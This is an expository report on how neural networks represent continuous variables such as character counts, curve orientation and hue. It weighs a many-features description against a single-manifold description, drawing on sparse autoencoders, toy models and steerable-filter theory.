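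The researchers searched a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten whose activity rose and fell smoothly with the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two features were active. The ranges were wider at higher counts, much as animals' sense of number becomes coarser for larger quantities.

They then ignored the features and averaged the model's activation vectors at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. When the researchers rebuilt the vectors from the ten features alone, the rebuilt vectors followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Apart from this small error, the activity of the ten features and the position on this one-dimensional manifold are therefore two descriptions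 of the same count.

The count is a one-dimensional quantity, but the model represents it along a curve that winds through six dimensions, so that all the vectors have similar lengths and distant counts still point in clearly different directions. The curve is a compromise between using one dimension and using 150. If the model placed all 150 counts along one ray, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so the vector for 150 would be enormously longer than the vector for 1. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activation vectors to a standard length, which would remove most of that difference. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this problem but use 150 dimensions.

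The winding produces *ringing*, a fading series of ripples in the similarity between vectors. Gurnee and colleagues considered a circle of vectors in which each is similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. This arrangement needs many dimensions, so they computed the best approximation in five. In the approximation, similarity to a given vector becomes negative as one moves away from it, then positive again, with each ripple weaker than the last. The model's own vectors for character counts show the same pattern, as does a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the others. They add that Olah had predicted such ripples for the curve features of InceptionV1, and that Gorton later observed them.

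The result on Olah's second test is mixed. Dictionaries of different sizes produced count features with very similar ranges, so the researchers call this division "in some sense canonical". They suspect the start of the line anchors the division, because a count can't go below zero. A circle of orientations has no starting point, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a standard division of curves. Some count features also split. Three were active over the same range, about 20 to 45 characters, but differed in their response to the width of the line.

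The two descriptions also differ in length. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model compares the character count with the line width, using *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The feature description has to list how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. In the geometric description, the head's weights slide one curve along the other until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues consider the feature description true but needlessly long, and call the excess a "complexity tax".

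However, the researchers found the curve only because they had the features. Their first attempts to search for the count directly failed, partly because they had not realised that the model represents the count and the line width separately. This is a practical reason to keep both descriptions, even where the manifold gives the simpler explanation.

### The harmonics of ten identical detectors

The curve block that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1 contains several harmonics, and they present it as the continuous variable that the curve detectors read from. A calculation made for this report on the ten-detector code shows what a family of separate detectors would produce.

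Let r(θ) be the response of the 0-degree detector to a curve at angle θ. It equals cos 2θ up to 45 degrees on either side and zero beyond. Like any periodic function with a symmetrical peak, it is a sum of cosines:

r(θ) = c₀ + c₁ cos θ + c₂ cos 2θ + c₃ cos 3θ + …

A detector tuned to another angle φ has the same response, shifted by φ. Its nth harmonic is

cₙ cos n(θ − φ) = cₙ (cos nφ cos nθ + sin nφ sin nθ)

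The shift changes the mixture of cosine and sine in each harmonic but not the harmonic's size, cₙ. Every detector therefore divides its variance among the harmonics in the same proportions, and so does the loop that all ten trace together. The nth harmonic's share is cₙ² / (c₁² + c₂² + …), which doesn't depend on the number of detectors.

For this tuning curve, cₙ is proportional to 4 cos(45° × n) / (4 − n²), except at n = 2, where the formula is undefined and the value is π/4. The values for n = 1 to 4 are 0.943, 0.785, 0.566 and 0.333. Their squares are 0.889, 0.617, 0.320 and 0.111, and the squares of all the harmonics sum to 1.967. The table gives the resulting percentages, along with those for other tuning curves. Its second column is the angle at which the response reaches zero.

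| Tuning curve | Zero at | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a cosine wave, as in the four-unit ReLU code | 90° | 84.1 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| The ten-detector code | 45° | 45.2 | 31.4 | 16.3 | 5.6 |
| A triangular peak | 45° | 41.6 | 30.3 | 17.5 | 7.6 |
| The ten-detector curve at half the width | 22.5° | 21.9 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 13.9 |

A family of separate detectors produces a loop with several strong harmonics, and narrower detectors produce more of them. The layer's raw response to drawn curves, at 43.6, 25.9, 16.8 and 7.4%, is close to both 45-degree rows. The block itself, with 59, 18 and 12% in its first three harmonics, matches them less well. Detectors wide enough to reach zero at 60 degrees would give 60, 31 and 8%, which fits only the block's first figure. This mismatch is consistent with the earlier sign that the block captures only part of what the layer represents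 about orientation.

So we can't tell from the harmonics whether the continuous variable came first and the detectors sample it, or the detectors came first. A network that started with a continuous loop and cut it into ten overlapping pieces would have the same activation vectors as one that started with ten detectors.

The calculation may also explain why the character count fits into so few dimensions. The first three harmonics of the ten-detector code occupy six dimensions and account for 93% of the variance, close to the 95% that Gurnee and colleagues measured in six dimensions for the character count. The comparison is only rough, because a count doesn't wrap round as an angle does.

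### Permuting units and turning planes

If the ten detectors are evenly spaced, each of the first four harmonics traces a circle in its own plane, and these planes are at right angles to one another. Together they account for eight of the ten dimensions. The ninth is the average response. The tenth is a pattern that alternates between plus and minus from one detector to the next, which is the only part of the fifth harmonic that ten units can represent.

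Rotating the image by 36 degrees moves every response one place round the ring. Written in the other coordinates, this same permutation matrix turns the first plane by 36 degrees, the second by 72, the third by 108 and the fourth by 144. It leaves the average unchanged and flips the sign of the alternating pattern.

Turning the planes also works for rotations between the 36-degree steps, which don't permute the detectors. For a 10-degree rotation, the four planes turn by 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. For the curve at 30 degrees, this changes responses of 0.50, 0.98 and 0.10 into 0.27, 1.00 and 0.35, with the other seven within 0.06 of zero. The true responses to a curve at 40 degrees are 0.17, 0.99 and 0.44. The errors come from the harmonics above the fourth, which have no planes. Those harmonics account for less than 2% of the variance, and with twenty detectors of the same width, the part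 without a plane would fall below 0.2%.

Image-processing engineers have used this equivalence for decades. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, showed how to build an oriented filter at any angle as a weighted sum of a few fixed *basis filters*. Freeman (1992), in *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*, gives a simple example. One filter measures how brightness changes from left to right, and a second is the same filter turned by 90 degrees. The filter for angle θ is then exactly

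cos θ × (first filter) + sin θ × (second filter)

Nobody needs to store or apply the filter for 30 degrees separately, because 0.87 times the first output plus 0.50 times the second gives the same result. Freeman also proves that a pattern needs two basis filters for each harmonic in its angular profile, plus one if the profile's average is not zero. A sharply tuned filter has many harmonics, so it needs many basis filters.

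The basis filters can be rotated copies of one pattern, like a feature family, or they can be the harmonics. In *Steerable Wedge Filters for Local Orientation Analysis*, Simoncelli and Farid (1996) convert between the two with a fixed, invertible matrix, a discrete Fourier transform, so the conversion loses no information in either direction.

*The Fourier-Argand Representation* instead derives the basis that approximates all rotated versions of a pattern with the smallest squared error. This basis again consists of harmonics, and rotating the pattern only turns each harmonic within its plane. Principal component analysis and similar methods for interpreting networks also minimise squared error, so they will return harmonics from an evenly spaced family of identical detectors even if the network computes each detector separately.

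Networks can also be trained to represent a change in an image as a rotation of their internal vector. In *Interpretable Transformations with Encoder-Decoder Networks*, Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2017) divided this vector into small groups of numbers, applied the same rotation matrix to each group, and trained the network to redraw the input image as it would look after the corresponding change, such as a rotation or a new lighting direction. The rotation matrix doesn't alter the lengths of the groups or the angles between them, so these provide information about the object that stays the same when the image changes in this way.

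The researchers built that structure in, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku learned something similar. For most winding curves, no matrix slides the curve along itself, but one exists for a curve made of harmonics. Gurnee and colleagues show that the attention heads that compare the count with the line width approximately slide the curve in this way.

### Where the equivalence fails

The ReLU is the main obstacle to treating permutations and turning planes as the same thing. Bökman and Kahl's result implies that permuting ten units has the same outcome before or after a ReLU, but turning a plane does not. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) states that, in general, permutations are the only kind of symmetry compatible with every function that acts on units one at a time. For rotations, Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) prove a stricter result in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with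 Point-wise Activations*. If a network applies such functions and is exactly equivariant to every angle, it can only be invariant, so its activations cannot carry the orientation. A layer like mixed3b can represent orientation only because its symmetry is approximate.

This affects how far one can take the one-variable reading. Fel and colleagues treat the axes within a block as arbitrary. That is correct for a set of activation vectors, but in InceptionV1 the ReLU that produced those vectors acted along the axes of individual units, so those axes are privileged when the layer computes its activations. They are not privileged when later layers use the activations, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs and can use a harmonic as easily as the output of one detector.

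Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the *residual stream*, where Gurnee and colleagues found the character count. No ReLU acts directly on the stream, so none of its axes are special in this way. Olah's second test may therefore give different results for curves in InceptionV1 and for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Unequal copies cause a different problem. Suppose the ten-detector code loses its detector at 0 degrees, leaving a gap like those in the real curve family. A 36-degree turn no longer corresponds to any permutation of the remaining nine detectors. The first harmonic now traces an ellipse about 11% narrower in one direction than the other, and its plane is no longer perpendicular to the second harmonic's plane. A full-strength curve at 0 degrees produces a vector only 40% as long as before, so someone who reads length as strength would mistake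 it for a faint curve.

The percentages in the table would not change, because they depend only on the shape of the tuning curves, not their positions. Measuring the variance in each harmonic is therefore a poor way to check whether a family is complete. The character count is also irregular, because its features widen along the line, but harmonics explain at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible choice of the same number of directions.

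Finally, there may be two curves at one position. In the worked example, curves at 30 and 210 degrees cancelled in the cosine-sine code but not in the ten-detector code. The difference comes from how narrow the detectors are, not from their being separate. Simoncelli and Farid's filters blurred the two lines of a cross together when they used five harmonics but separated them when they used nine. Even the ten-detector code has trouble separating curves at similar angles. Curves at 20 and 40 degrees give totals of 0.94, 1.84 and 0.44 at the first three detectors, which are hard to tell from the 1.00, 1.96 and 0.21 given by one double-strength curve at 30 degrees.

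These sums assume that the responses to two curves add, which may not be true in the real network. According to *Curve Detectors*, a curve more than 45 degrees from a unit's preferred orientation pushes the unit below zero before the ReLU. If two opposing curves are in view, each could therefore partly cancel the input that the other gives its matching detector, before the ReLU is applied.

Olah's conditions do not settle the question either. If the curves at 30 and 210 degrees are two one-dimensional features, composition as addition applies, and their sum is a legitimate code for both. If they are two values of one feature, the conditions do not specify what should happen, because addition is defined only for different features. Choosing a description for a pair of curves therefore means making a claim about what the network can represent.

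## Whether the network or the analysis tool divides the variable

An SAE with a larger dictionary can cut a smooth loop of activation vectors into more pieces, so the number of features in a family may reflect the SAE rather than the network. If the network itself divides orientation into ranges, the many-features view has a basis in the network. On this question, the views differ about what the network does as well as how best to describe it.

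### A toy network with features round a circle

In Anthropic's notes of May 2023, Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked whether we should expect a network to divide a continuous variable without any help from an analysis tool. They adapted a small model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which squeezes many inputs through a narrower hidden layer and then tries to rebuild them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one input feature's position in the hidden layer, called its *embedding*. Training adjusts W and the biases b to make x̂ as close as possible to x. In the original version, the features are independent, and the width of the hidden layer limits how many fit. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes three cases: the represented features are at right angles to each other, some features are in superposition while others drop out, or all features are in superposition.

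Olah and Batson instead placed a large number of features at equal angles round a circle. For each training example they drew a random angle θ and a random strength s, and gave the feature at angle φ the value

x_φ = s cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ|/ℓ is at most 90°, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ sets how finely the model has to distinguish positions on the circle. With ℓ = 1, an example activates features up to 90 degrees away. With ℓ = 1/2, it activates features up to 45 degrees away, as in the ten-detector code.

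At small length scales, the embeddings broke up into separate groups instead of forming a smooth loop. Olah and Batson call this "emergent discretization" and suggest that it may be what researchers mean by features. They describe the results as extremely preliminary. They had seen hints that the grouping at the smallest length scale was an optimisation failure, meaning that training had got stuck and a better arrangement existed.

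A smooth loop fits the responses less well when the length scale ℓ is short. Without the ReLU, a model with two hidden dimensions can preserve only one harmonic, and the first harmonic holds 22% of the variance of narrow responses (ℓ = 1/4), compared with 84% for wide ones (ℓ = 1).

The ReLU partly solves this problem, since a flat circle with a threshold works for examples of one strength but not for a range of strengths. Suppose that ℓ = 1/2 and the embeddings stay on a flat circle. For an example of strength 1, the output is 3.41 cos(φ − θ) − 2.41, with negative values set to zero. It peaks at 1 and reaches zero 45 degrees away. At 22.5 degrees it is 0.74, close to the target of 0.71. But the bias of −2.41 doesn't shrink when the example is fainter. At strength 0.5, the highest value before the ReLU is 1.71 − 2.41 = −0.70, so the output is zero everywhere.

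Separate groups avoid that problem. Four groups at right angles need no bias, because an example in one group adds nothing to the two neighbouring groups, and the ReLU removes the negative amount it adds to the opposite one. However, features within a group become indistinguishable, and an example on the border between two groups produces an output that is too broad.

The toy model is weaker evidence for the many-features view than the phrase "emergent discretization" suggests. Its target output is already a set of narrow responses, so it can't explain why a network trained on photographs would produce them. Its ReLU also acts on the output, while the grouping occurs in the hidden layer, so the groups are clusters of directions rather than units like the curve detectors.

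The closest later experiment, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), varied the width of the hidden layer instead of the length scale. It used the same kind of model on features whose correlations form a circle. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the embeddings lay on a circle. With six or more, they formed opposite pairs, in which activating one feature pushes its partner below zero and the ReLU removes the error. As the width approached the number of inputs, each feature got its own direction.

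So the same features can form a loop, a set of pairs or a plain list, depending on the size of the hidden layer. In a larger model that compressed word counts for a 10,000-word vocabulary into 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings of the twelve months also formed a circle. This weakens the idea that networks discretise continuous variables by default.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

The toy model has no SAE. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite situation, in which the manifold is known to be continuous and any division must come from the SAE. They say an SAE *captures* a manifold if one small, fixed group of dictionary entries can rebuild every point on it to within a chosen error. The number of entries cannot exceed the dimension of the flat subspace containing the manifold, so a circle allows at most two.

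They then proved sufficient conditions for this. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, some k dictionary entries span exactly that subspace, and the SAE reconstructs the manifold well. Suppose also that any two entries in the whole dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). Then those k entries capture the manifold, with an error of the same order as the SAE's reconstruction error.

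The last condition is strict: any two entries must be more than about 71 degrees apart for a circle (k = 2), and more than about 85 degrees apart for a loop with three harmonics (k = 6). A dictionary that already tiles a loop fails this condition because neighbouring tiles point in similar directions.

The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised procedure that may use negative coefficients. An SAE with a ReLU can only use non-negative ones, so two dictionary entries cover only the wedge between them, and a full circle around the origin needs at least three. The theorem shows that a dictionary can contain a compact description of a manifold, but not that a trained SAE will use it.

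When capture fails, an SAE can still rebuild the manifold by tiling it, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so:

| Regime | Entries for the whole manifold | Active at any one point | Typical pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about as many as the subspace has dimensions | all of them | fire together |
| Shattering | many | one or a few | exclude each other |
| Dilution | many | a group that shifts gradually along the manifold | mixed |

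In shattering, the number of entries grows with the size of the manifold rather than its number of dimensions. In dilution, several redundant entries also cover each region, and the total number of entries is often ten times the number of dimensions.

To find out when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, with six versions of each of eight shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. Each of the two million training vectors was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 entries and varied how many could be active at once from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they selected the few entries that covered it best and measured how much of its variance those entries alone could reproduce.

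The score was highest with about four active entries. With fewer, unrelated groups of entries shared each manifold, and with more, a growing number of redundant entries fired at each point. The peak is surprisingly low, because the eight shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them at once should take ten or eleven active entries. The groups of entries belonging to each manifold were also clearest with 8 to 16 active entries. The benchmark shows that the sparsity setting alone can move an SAE between regimes, but it doesn't show which setting to use on a real network.

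### Putting the fragments back together

If an SAE has scattered a manifold over many entries, one can try to regroup them. The obvious way is to cluster entries that point in similar directions, but tiles on opposite sides of a loop may not point in similar directions, and the entries that capture a subspace may be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues used an *Ising model* instead, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They recorded only whether each entry i was on (sᵢ = +1) or off (sᵢ = −1), and fitted the distribution

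p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each entry is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures whether two entries tend to fire together or exclude each other, given the states of all the others. A standard clustering algorithm then searches for groups of entries with strong couplings of either sign.

The signs of the couplings also indicate the regime. Bhalla and colleagues average them over all the pairs in a group, which gives +1 if every pair fires together and −1 if every pair is mutually exclusive. One can compute the same average for the ten-detector code. Among images that contain a single curve, only adjacent detectors fire together more often than chance. If the couplings had the same signs as these simple frequencies, 10 of the 45 pairs would be positive and 35 negative, for an average of −0.56. Ten ordinary units would then look much like a shattered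 manifold, even without an SAE, so one can infer from a negative average that a variable has been tiled, but not whether the network or the SAE tiled it.

The team applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, using five types of SAE with up to 65,536 entries. They studied manifolds for variables such as days, years, temperatures and colours. As they included more of the best entries, the share of variance explained kept rising well after the number of entries had passed the number of dimensions of each manifold, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime. In Goodfire's account of the work, one entry fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of a temperature curve. For the years variable, many SAEs had some entries that were active for one year in every ten and others for the decade.

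The regrouping found known manifolds, such as the one for temperature, and a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. But in a small test with three manifolds, a simpler measure, how often one entry fires when another does, separated the groups about as well as the Ising couplings did. Bhalla and colleagues regard regrouping as a workaround, because entries that contribute to several manifolds make the statistics less clear.

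Their comparison of different SAEs bears most directly on whether the network or the tool divides the variable. The individual entries of two SAEs matched poorly, but the SAEs matched closely when the researchers compared only the activity on a single manifold. If the network had divided these variables at fixed places, we would expect different SAEs to find the same divisions. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a counterexample, since Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges with dictionaries of different sizes. The tool may therefore contribute more to the division of some variables than others, even within language models.

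### How a growing dictionary can spend its entries on one manifold

Tiling also has an economic side. An SAE has a limited number of entries, and every entry that covers another stretch of a loop is unavailable for a rarer feature. Michaud and colleagues wrote the total loss of an SAE as

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of entries assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on it. The best SAE places each new entry where it reduces this sum the most.

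Suppose that curves occur in 10% of inputs, and that one more curve entry would reduce the loss on each curve by only 0.0001. The average loss per input would then fall by 0.00001. An entry for a feature that occurs once in a million inputs can reduce the average by at most 0.000001, if missing the feature adds 1 to the loss each time. Dividing curves again would therefore reduce the loss at least ten times as much, even though the SAE already represents curves well.

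Whether this continues depends on how quickly features become rarer and how quickly extra dictionary entries reduce the loss on a manifold. Let the frequency of the ith most common feature be proportional to i^−(1+α), and let the loss on a manifold with n entries be proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, further tiling soon reduces the loss less than finding new features would, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size, N. If β is smaller, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds five times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

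Michaud and colleagues then trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to measure the rates. The SAEs used dozens of entries on a circle of fixed radius before the loss stopped falling, and at least 10,000 on hollow spheres in more dimensions. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two entries per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Real features vary in strength in roughly this way, so the researchers consider this result the best argument that SAEs don't waste their dictionaries on tiling.

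The reason is probably the same as for the flat circle in the toy model. On a circle in two dimensions, an entry can respond to a narrow range of angles only if it subtracts a threshold. If the threshold limits the range to 45 degrees on either side at strength 1, the range widens to 69 degrees at strength 2, and the entry does not respond at all at strength 0.5. On a loop with several harmonics, a weighted sum can pick out a narrow range without a threshold. The levelling-off may therefore not apply to InceptionV1's curve loop, which has at least three strong harmonics. Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how ripples from such harmonics affect the result.

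Estimates from real SAEs are inconclusive. The researchers measured how the frequencies of entries fall with rank in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs, and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They interpreted these as values of α from 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula gives the slope as −(1 + α), which makes α negative and would put those SAEs on the harmless side. Tiling also distorts the frequencies, so neither interpretation is reliable.

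Fine tiling would also produce many entries that point in almost the same direction. Such entries were rare in the Gemma Scope SAEs. But in an SAE with 7,680 entries trained on mixed3b, the layer with the ten curve detectors, a meaningful fraction of entries had a very close neighbour. Some may be neighbouring tiles on a curve loop, but they may also be duplicates, since the sparsity penalty does little to prevent an SAE from learning the same entry twice.

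### The curve units need no autoencoder

Researchers found the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 by looking at single units, without SAEs, so whatever SAEs do to a smooth loop cannot explain the units' bell-shaped responses.

Even Gorton's SAEs support this reply. Rotating every activation vector in the same way would not change an SAE's reconstruction error or sparsity penalty, so its objective contains no information about which axes belong to single units. Yet some of the curve features that Gorton's SAEs found closely matched the known units, which we would not expect if the SAEs had divided the loop at arbitrary places.

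So the network itself divides the variable in this layer, at least into ranges of roughly the width of the curve detectors. This is the best evidence for the many-features view, but how strong it is depends on why the network divides the variable, because the boundaries matter under only some explanations.

### Why non-negative units tile

The best-developed explanation concerns the sign of the activations. Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, studied networks whose outputs should be similar for similar inputs. For every pair of inputs x and x′, with outputs y and y′, training tries to make

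(x·x′ − t − y·y′)²

small, where t is a similarity threshold. With no threshold and no limit on the sign of the outputs, the best solution projects the inputs onto their main directions of variation. For inputs on a ring, those are the cosine and the sine.

If the outputs can't be negative, the solution changes completely. Take curves at 30 and 210 degrees, whose cosine-sine vectors have a similarity of −1. Two vectors without negative entries can't have a similarity below zero, and they reach zero only if no unit is active in both. Inputs that differ enough must therefore activate different units. Sengupta and colleagues worked with a simplified version of the objective that also limits the length of the outputs. They showed that the response

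A [cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ]₊

meets the conditions for an optimum, where the brackets with a plus sign stand for a ReLU. Each unit prefers an angle φ and responds up to an angle ψ on either side. Numerical solutions had the same form.

This turns a continuous variable into a family of detectors without a classification task, labels or an SAE, but it doesn't determine how many detectors the family has. The exact solution has a unit for every angle φ, and a network with finitely many units approximates it. The threshold t determines how wide the detectors are, but whoever builds the network chooses the number of units.

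Later networks of this type also tiled less artificial manifolds. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) describes a network with 100 output units that learned from 71 pictures of a shoe, each rotated five degrees further than the last. Individual units came to respond to narrow ranges of the shoe's angle. The manifold consists of handwritten zeros in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), and is a ring or the outline of a rabbit in *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026). In both papers, the units again divided the manifold into overlapping ranges.

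These results have the same gap as the fixed-radius circle. The ring in the theory has a constant radius and the shoe pictures were scaled to the same length, but the curves in InceptionV1's input images vary in contrast. InceptionV1 also wasn't trained with the objective that the theory covers.

A ReLU does not make tiling inevitable, either. In one experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a model with a ReLU in its hidden layer only had to reproduce its input. It learned positive biases that kept its units above zero, where a ReLU has no effect. A network could encode an orientation θ in the same way with two units, 1 + s cos θ and 1 + s sin θ, where the strength s is at most 1. Neither unit goes below zero, and together they give both the angle and the strength.

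Curve unit 379 in InceptionV1 is active in only 11% of cases, so the network evidently doesn't use the two shifted units. The ReLU makes a sparse, local code possible, but some other pressure must make that code better than the two shifted units.

### What the next layer gains

One such pressure could come from the next layer, which begins by taking weighted sums. A weighted sum of a cosine and a sine has the form a cos θ + b sin θ, which has a single broad peak and always takes opposite values at 0 and 180 degrees. No choice of weights can therefore produce a unit that responds to arcs facing up or down but not sideways. With ten detectors, the next layer can produce one by giving positive weights to the detectors at 0 and 180 degrees, because each weight adjusts the response to one range of angles without affecting distant ones.

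The network similarly needs narrow detectors when several curves occur at one position, because these detectors distinguish the curves better than a cosine-sine pair does. Circles and tight curves must make such overlaps common in photographs.

However, both advantages come from the number of harmonics, not from the separate detectors. A layer could carry the first four harmonics in eight numbers, and the next layer could form almost the same weighted sums from them as from ten detectors. The sums the next layer has to form explain why the curve loop bends through many dimensions, but not why each unit covers a single stretch of it. Explaining that still requires the ReLU and some benefit from keeping most units at zero.

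If this is right, the ten detectors are real parts of InceptionV1, but the boundaries between them have no special meaning. The network uses several detectors because it represents orientation at a certain resolution with non-negative units. Ten detectors shifted by 18 degrees would work equally well, apart from the effect of any uneven distribution of orientations in the photographs. This resembles the one-variable view's comparison to a ruler, except that the marks are in the network rather than in the analysis tool.

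### The cost of tiling more than one variable

Tiling takes many more detectors when a feature has several variables. The ten-detector code keeps an average of 2.5 detectors active, each with a reach of 45 degrees. The table shows how many detectors would keep the same average for other kinds of variable, and compares them with a smooth code that uses few numbers.

| Variable | Share of values that one detector covers | Detectors | Numbers in a smooth code |
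|---|---|---|---|
| One angle | 25% | 10 | 2 |
| Direction in three dimensions | 14.6% | 17 | 3 |
| Two independent angles | 6.25% | 40 | 4 |
| Full rotation in three dimensions | 2.5% | 100 | 6 |

Sengupta and colleagues also derived tiling solutions for the second and fourth rows, so this growth could occur in networks with non-negative units. A complete grid with ten values for each of two angles would need 100 detectors, about a fifth of the 480 units in the layer mixed3b. Adding a third variable with ten values would raise the number to 1,000.

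The comparison is biased toward the smooth codes, though, because they have only one harmonic per angle. A smooth code that matches the first four harmonics of the ten-detector code, plus the average, has nine numbers for one angle and 9 × 9 = 81 for two, which is not much fewer than the detector code's 100. In either code, a network needs this many numbers mainly because it resolves both variables jointly.

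A network can use fewer units by tiling the variables separately, with ten detectors for orientation and ten for hue. But then a red edge at 0 degrees and a green edge at 90 together activate the same units as a green edge at 0 and a red edge at 90. InceptionV1 seems to avoid a full grid in another way, with curve detectors that divide orientation finely but respond to a wide range of radii. For colour contrasts, where it matters which colour is on which side, it has detectors for combinations of hue and orientation.

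On the many-features view, the number of features depends on which combinations of values the network distinguishes, and it can rise steeply with each added variable. The one-variable view gives a much shorter description, but by itself it doesn't predict which variables a network will combine and which it will keep separate.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to retrain InceptionV1 on the same photographs, replacing the ReLU in mixed3b with a function that groups the units in pairs, treats each pair's activations as a vector and changes only the vector's length. Such a function doesn't favour either unit's axis over any other direction in the pair's plane. If single units still responded to narrow ranges of orientation, the ReLU would not be the cause of that narrow tuning. If the activations traced a similar loop but the units had broad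 or irregular tuning, the task would explain the loop, and the ReLU would explain its division into detectors in the original network.

Doubling the number of units in mixed3b would test whether the number of curve detectors matters. If there were still about ten, that would suggest that orientation naturally divides into about that many parts. Twenty detectors with the same tuning width would mean that the detectors sample the same loop more densely, and twenty with narrower tuning would mean that the extra units give finer resolution.

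Some evidence suggests that width matters for position, though not for orientation. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) reports that units in fully connected networks learned to respond to small regions of the input. Together, these regions covered the whole input as the number of hidden units approached the number of inputs.

In both experiments, one could also train SAEs with several dictionary sizes on each network and test the SAE features and the network's units with the same drawn curves. If the number of curve features rose with dictionary size while the units stayed the same, the additional divisions would come from the SAE. If the number of curve features followed the number of curve units and hardly changed with dictionary size, the additional divisions would come from the network.

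## Colour in image networks and vision-language models

Hue is circular, like orientation, but people divide it into unequal named categories such as red, green and blue. If a network has the same categories, that would support the many-features view, because the number of features wouldn't depend on how many units or dictionary entries there are. A smooth circle of hues would instead be a second example for the one-variable view.

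### Hue, opponency and colour spaces

*Hue* is what words like "blue" and "purple" describe. *Saturation* is how colourful something looks relative to its brightness, and *lightness* is its brightness relative to a white surface in the same light. According to *A quantum information-based refoundation of color perception concepts* (2025), people can describe most hues in terms of others, but not the four *unique hues* (red, green, yellow and blue).

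Experimenters often choose their colours from *HSV*, a rearrangement of a screen's red, green and blue values. It places red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240 and magenta at 300. Equal steps in HSV don't look equal, so colour scientists use CIELAB, where distances approximate the differences people see. Its three coordinates are lightness, a* (from greenish to reddish) and b* (from bluish to yellowish). *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) puts the smallest difference an average person notices at about 2.3 CIELAB units.

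The a* and b* axes are examples of *colour opponency*, in which one signal represents the balance between two opposite colours. Two such signals work like the cosine-sine pair for orientation. The proportions of the two colour signals give the hue, and their overall size gives the strength of the colour.

### Hue-tuned and opponent units

Convolutional networks seem to use a code of this kind in their first layer. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (Flachot and Gegenfurtner, 2018) reports that the colour units in AlexNet's first layer are broadly tuned to two directions in colour space. Before the ReLU, the response of a unit that computes a weighted sum of two opponent signals varies as the cosine of the angle between the hue shown and the unit's preferred hue. After the ReLU, the unit responds to only half of the hue circle. If the layer has units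 tuned to both ends of each direction, it has the four-detector version of the cosine-sine code.

Later layers divide the hue circle more finely. *Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017) reports that a trained network represents colour along opponent axes in the first layer. Beyond that layer, units respond to single colours from all round the hue circle, and in deeper layers colour becomes entangled with shape. The same network can therefore represent hue first as two variables and then as a family of detectors.

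In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk measured tuning curves directly by showing VGG-19, another image classifier, 100 plain images of different hues. Most colour-sensitive units had one or two peaks, even in deep layers. One unit responded to both red and green, and another to almost every hue except one. A unit in the fifth block of layers responded mainly to yellow buses, so it detects an object as much as a hue.

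Engilberge and colleagues compared each unit's average activation on colour and greyscale images, and counted a unit as colour-sensitive if the difference exceeded two standard deviations for its layer. About 7.1% of the units in each layer passed, but the criterion partly determines that figure. If the differences were normally distributed around zero, about 5% of units would pass regardless of how the layer processed colour.

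Preferred hues are also unevenly distributed. In *Color for object recognition* (2021), Flachot and Gegenfurtner recoloured parts of the image patches that most activated units in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Preferred hues were spread widely in early layers but fell mainly along a blue-orange axis in late ones. In the smaller networks of *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020), trained units favoured green and magenta. Their sensitivity changed almost linearly with hue in networks with a narrow bottleneck layer, and very irregularly in shallow networks with a wide one.

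### The hue-to-hue circuit

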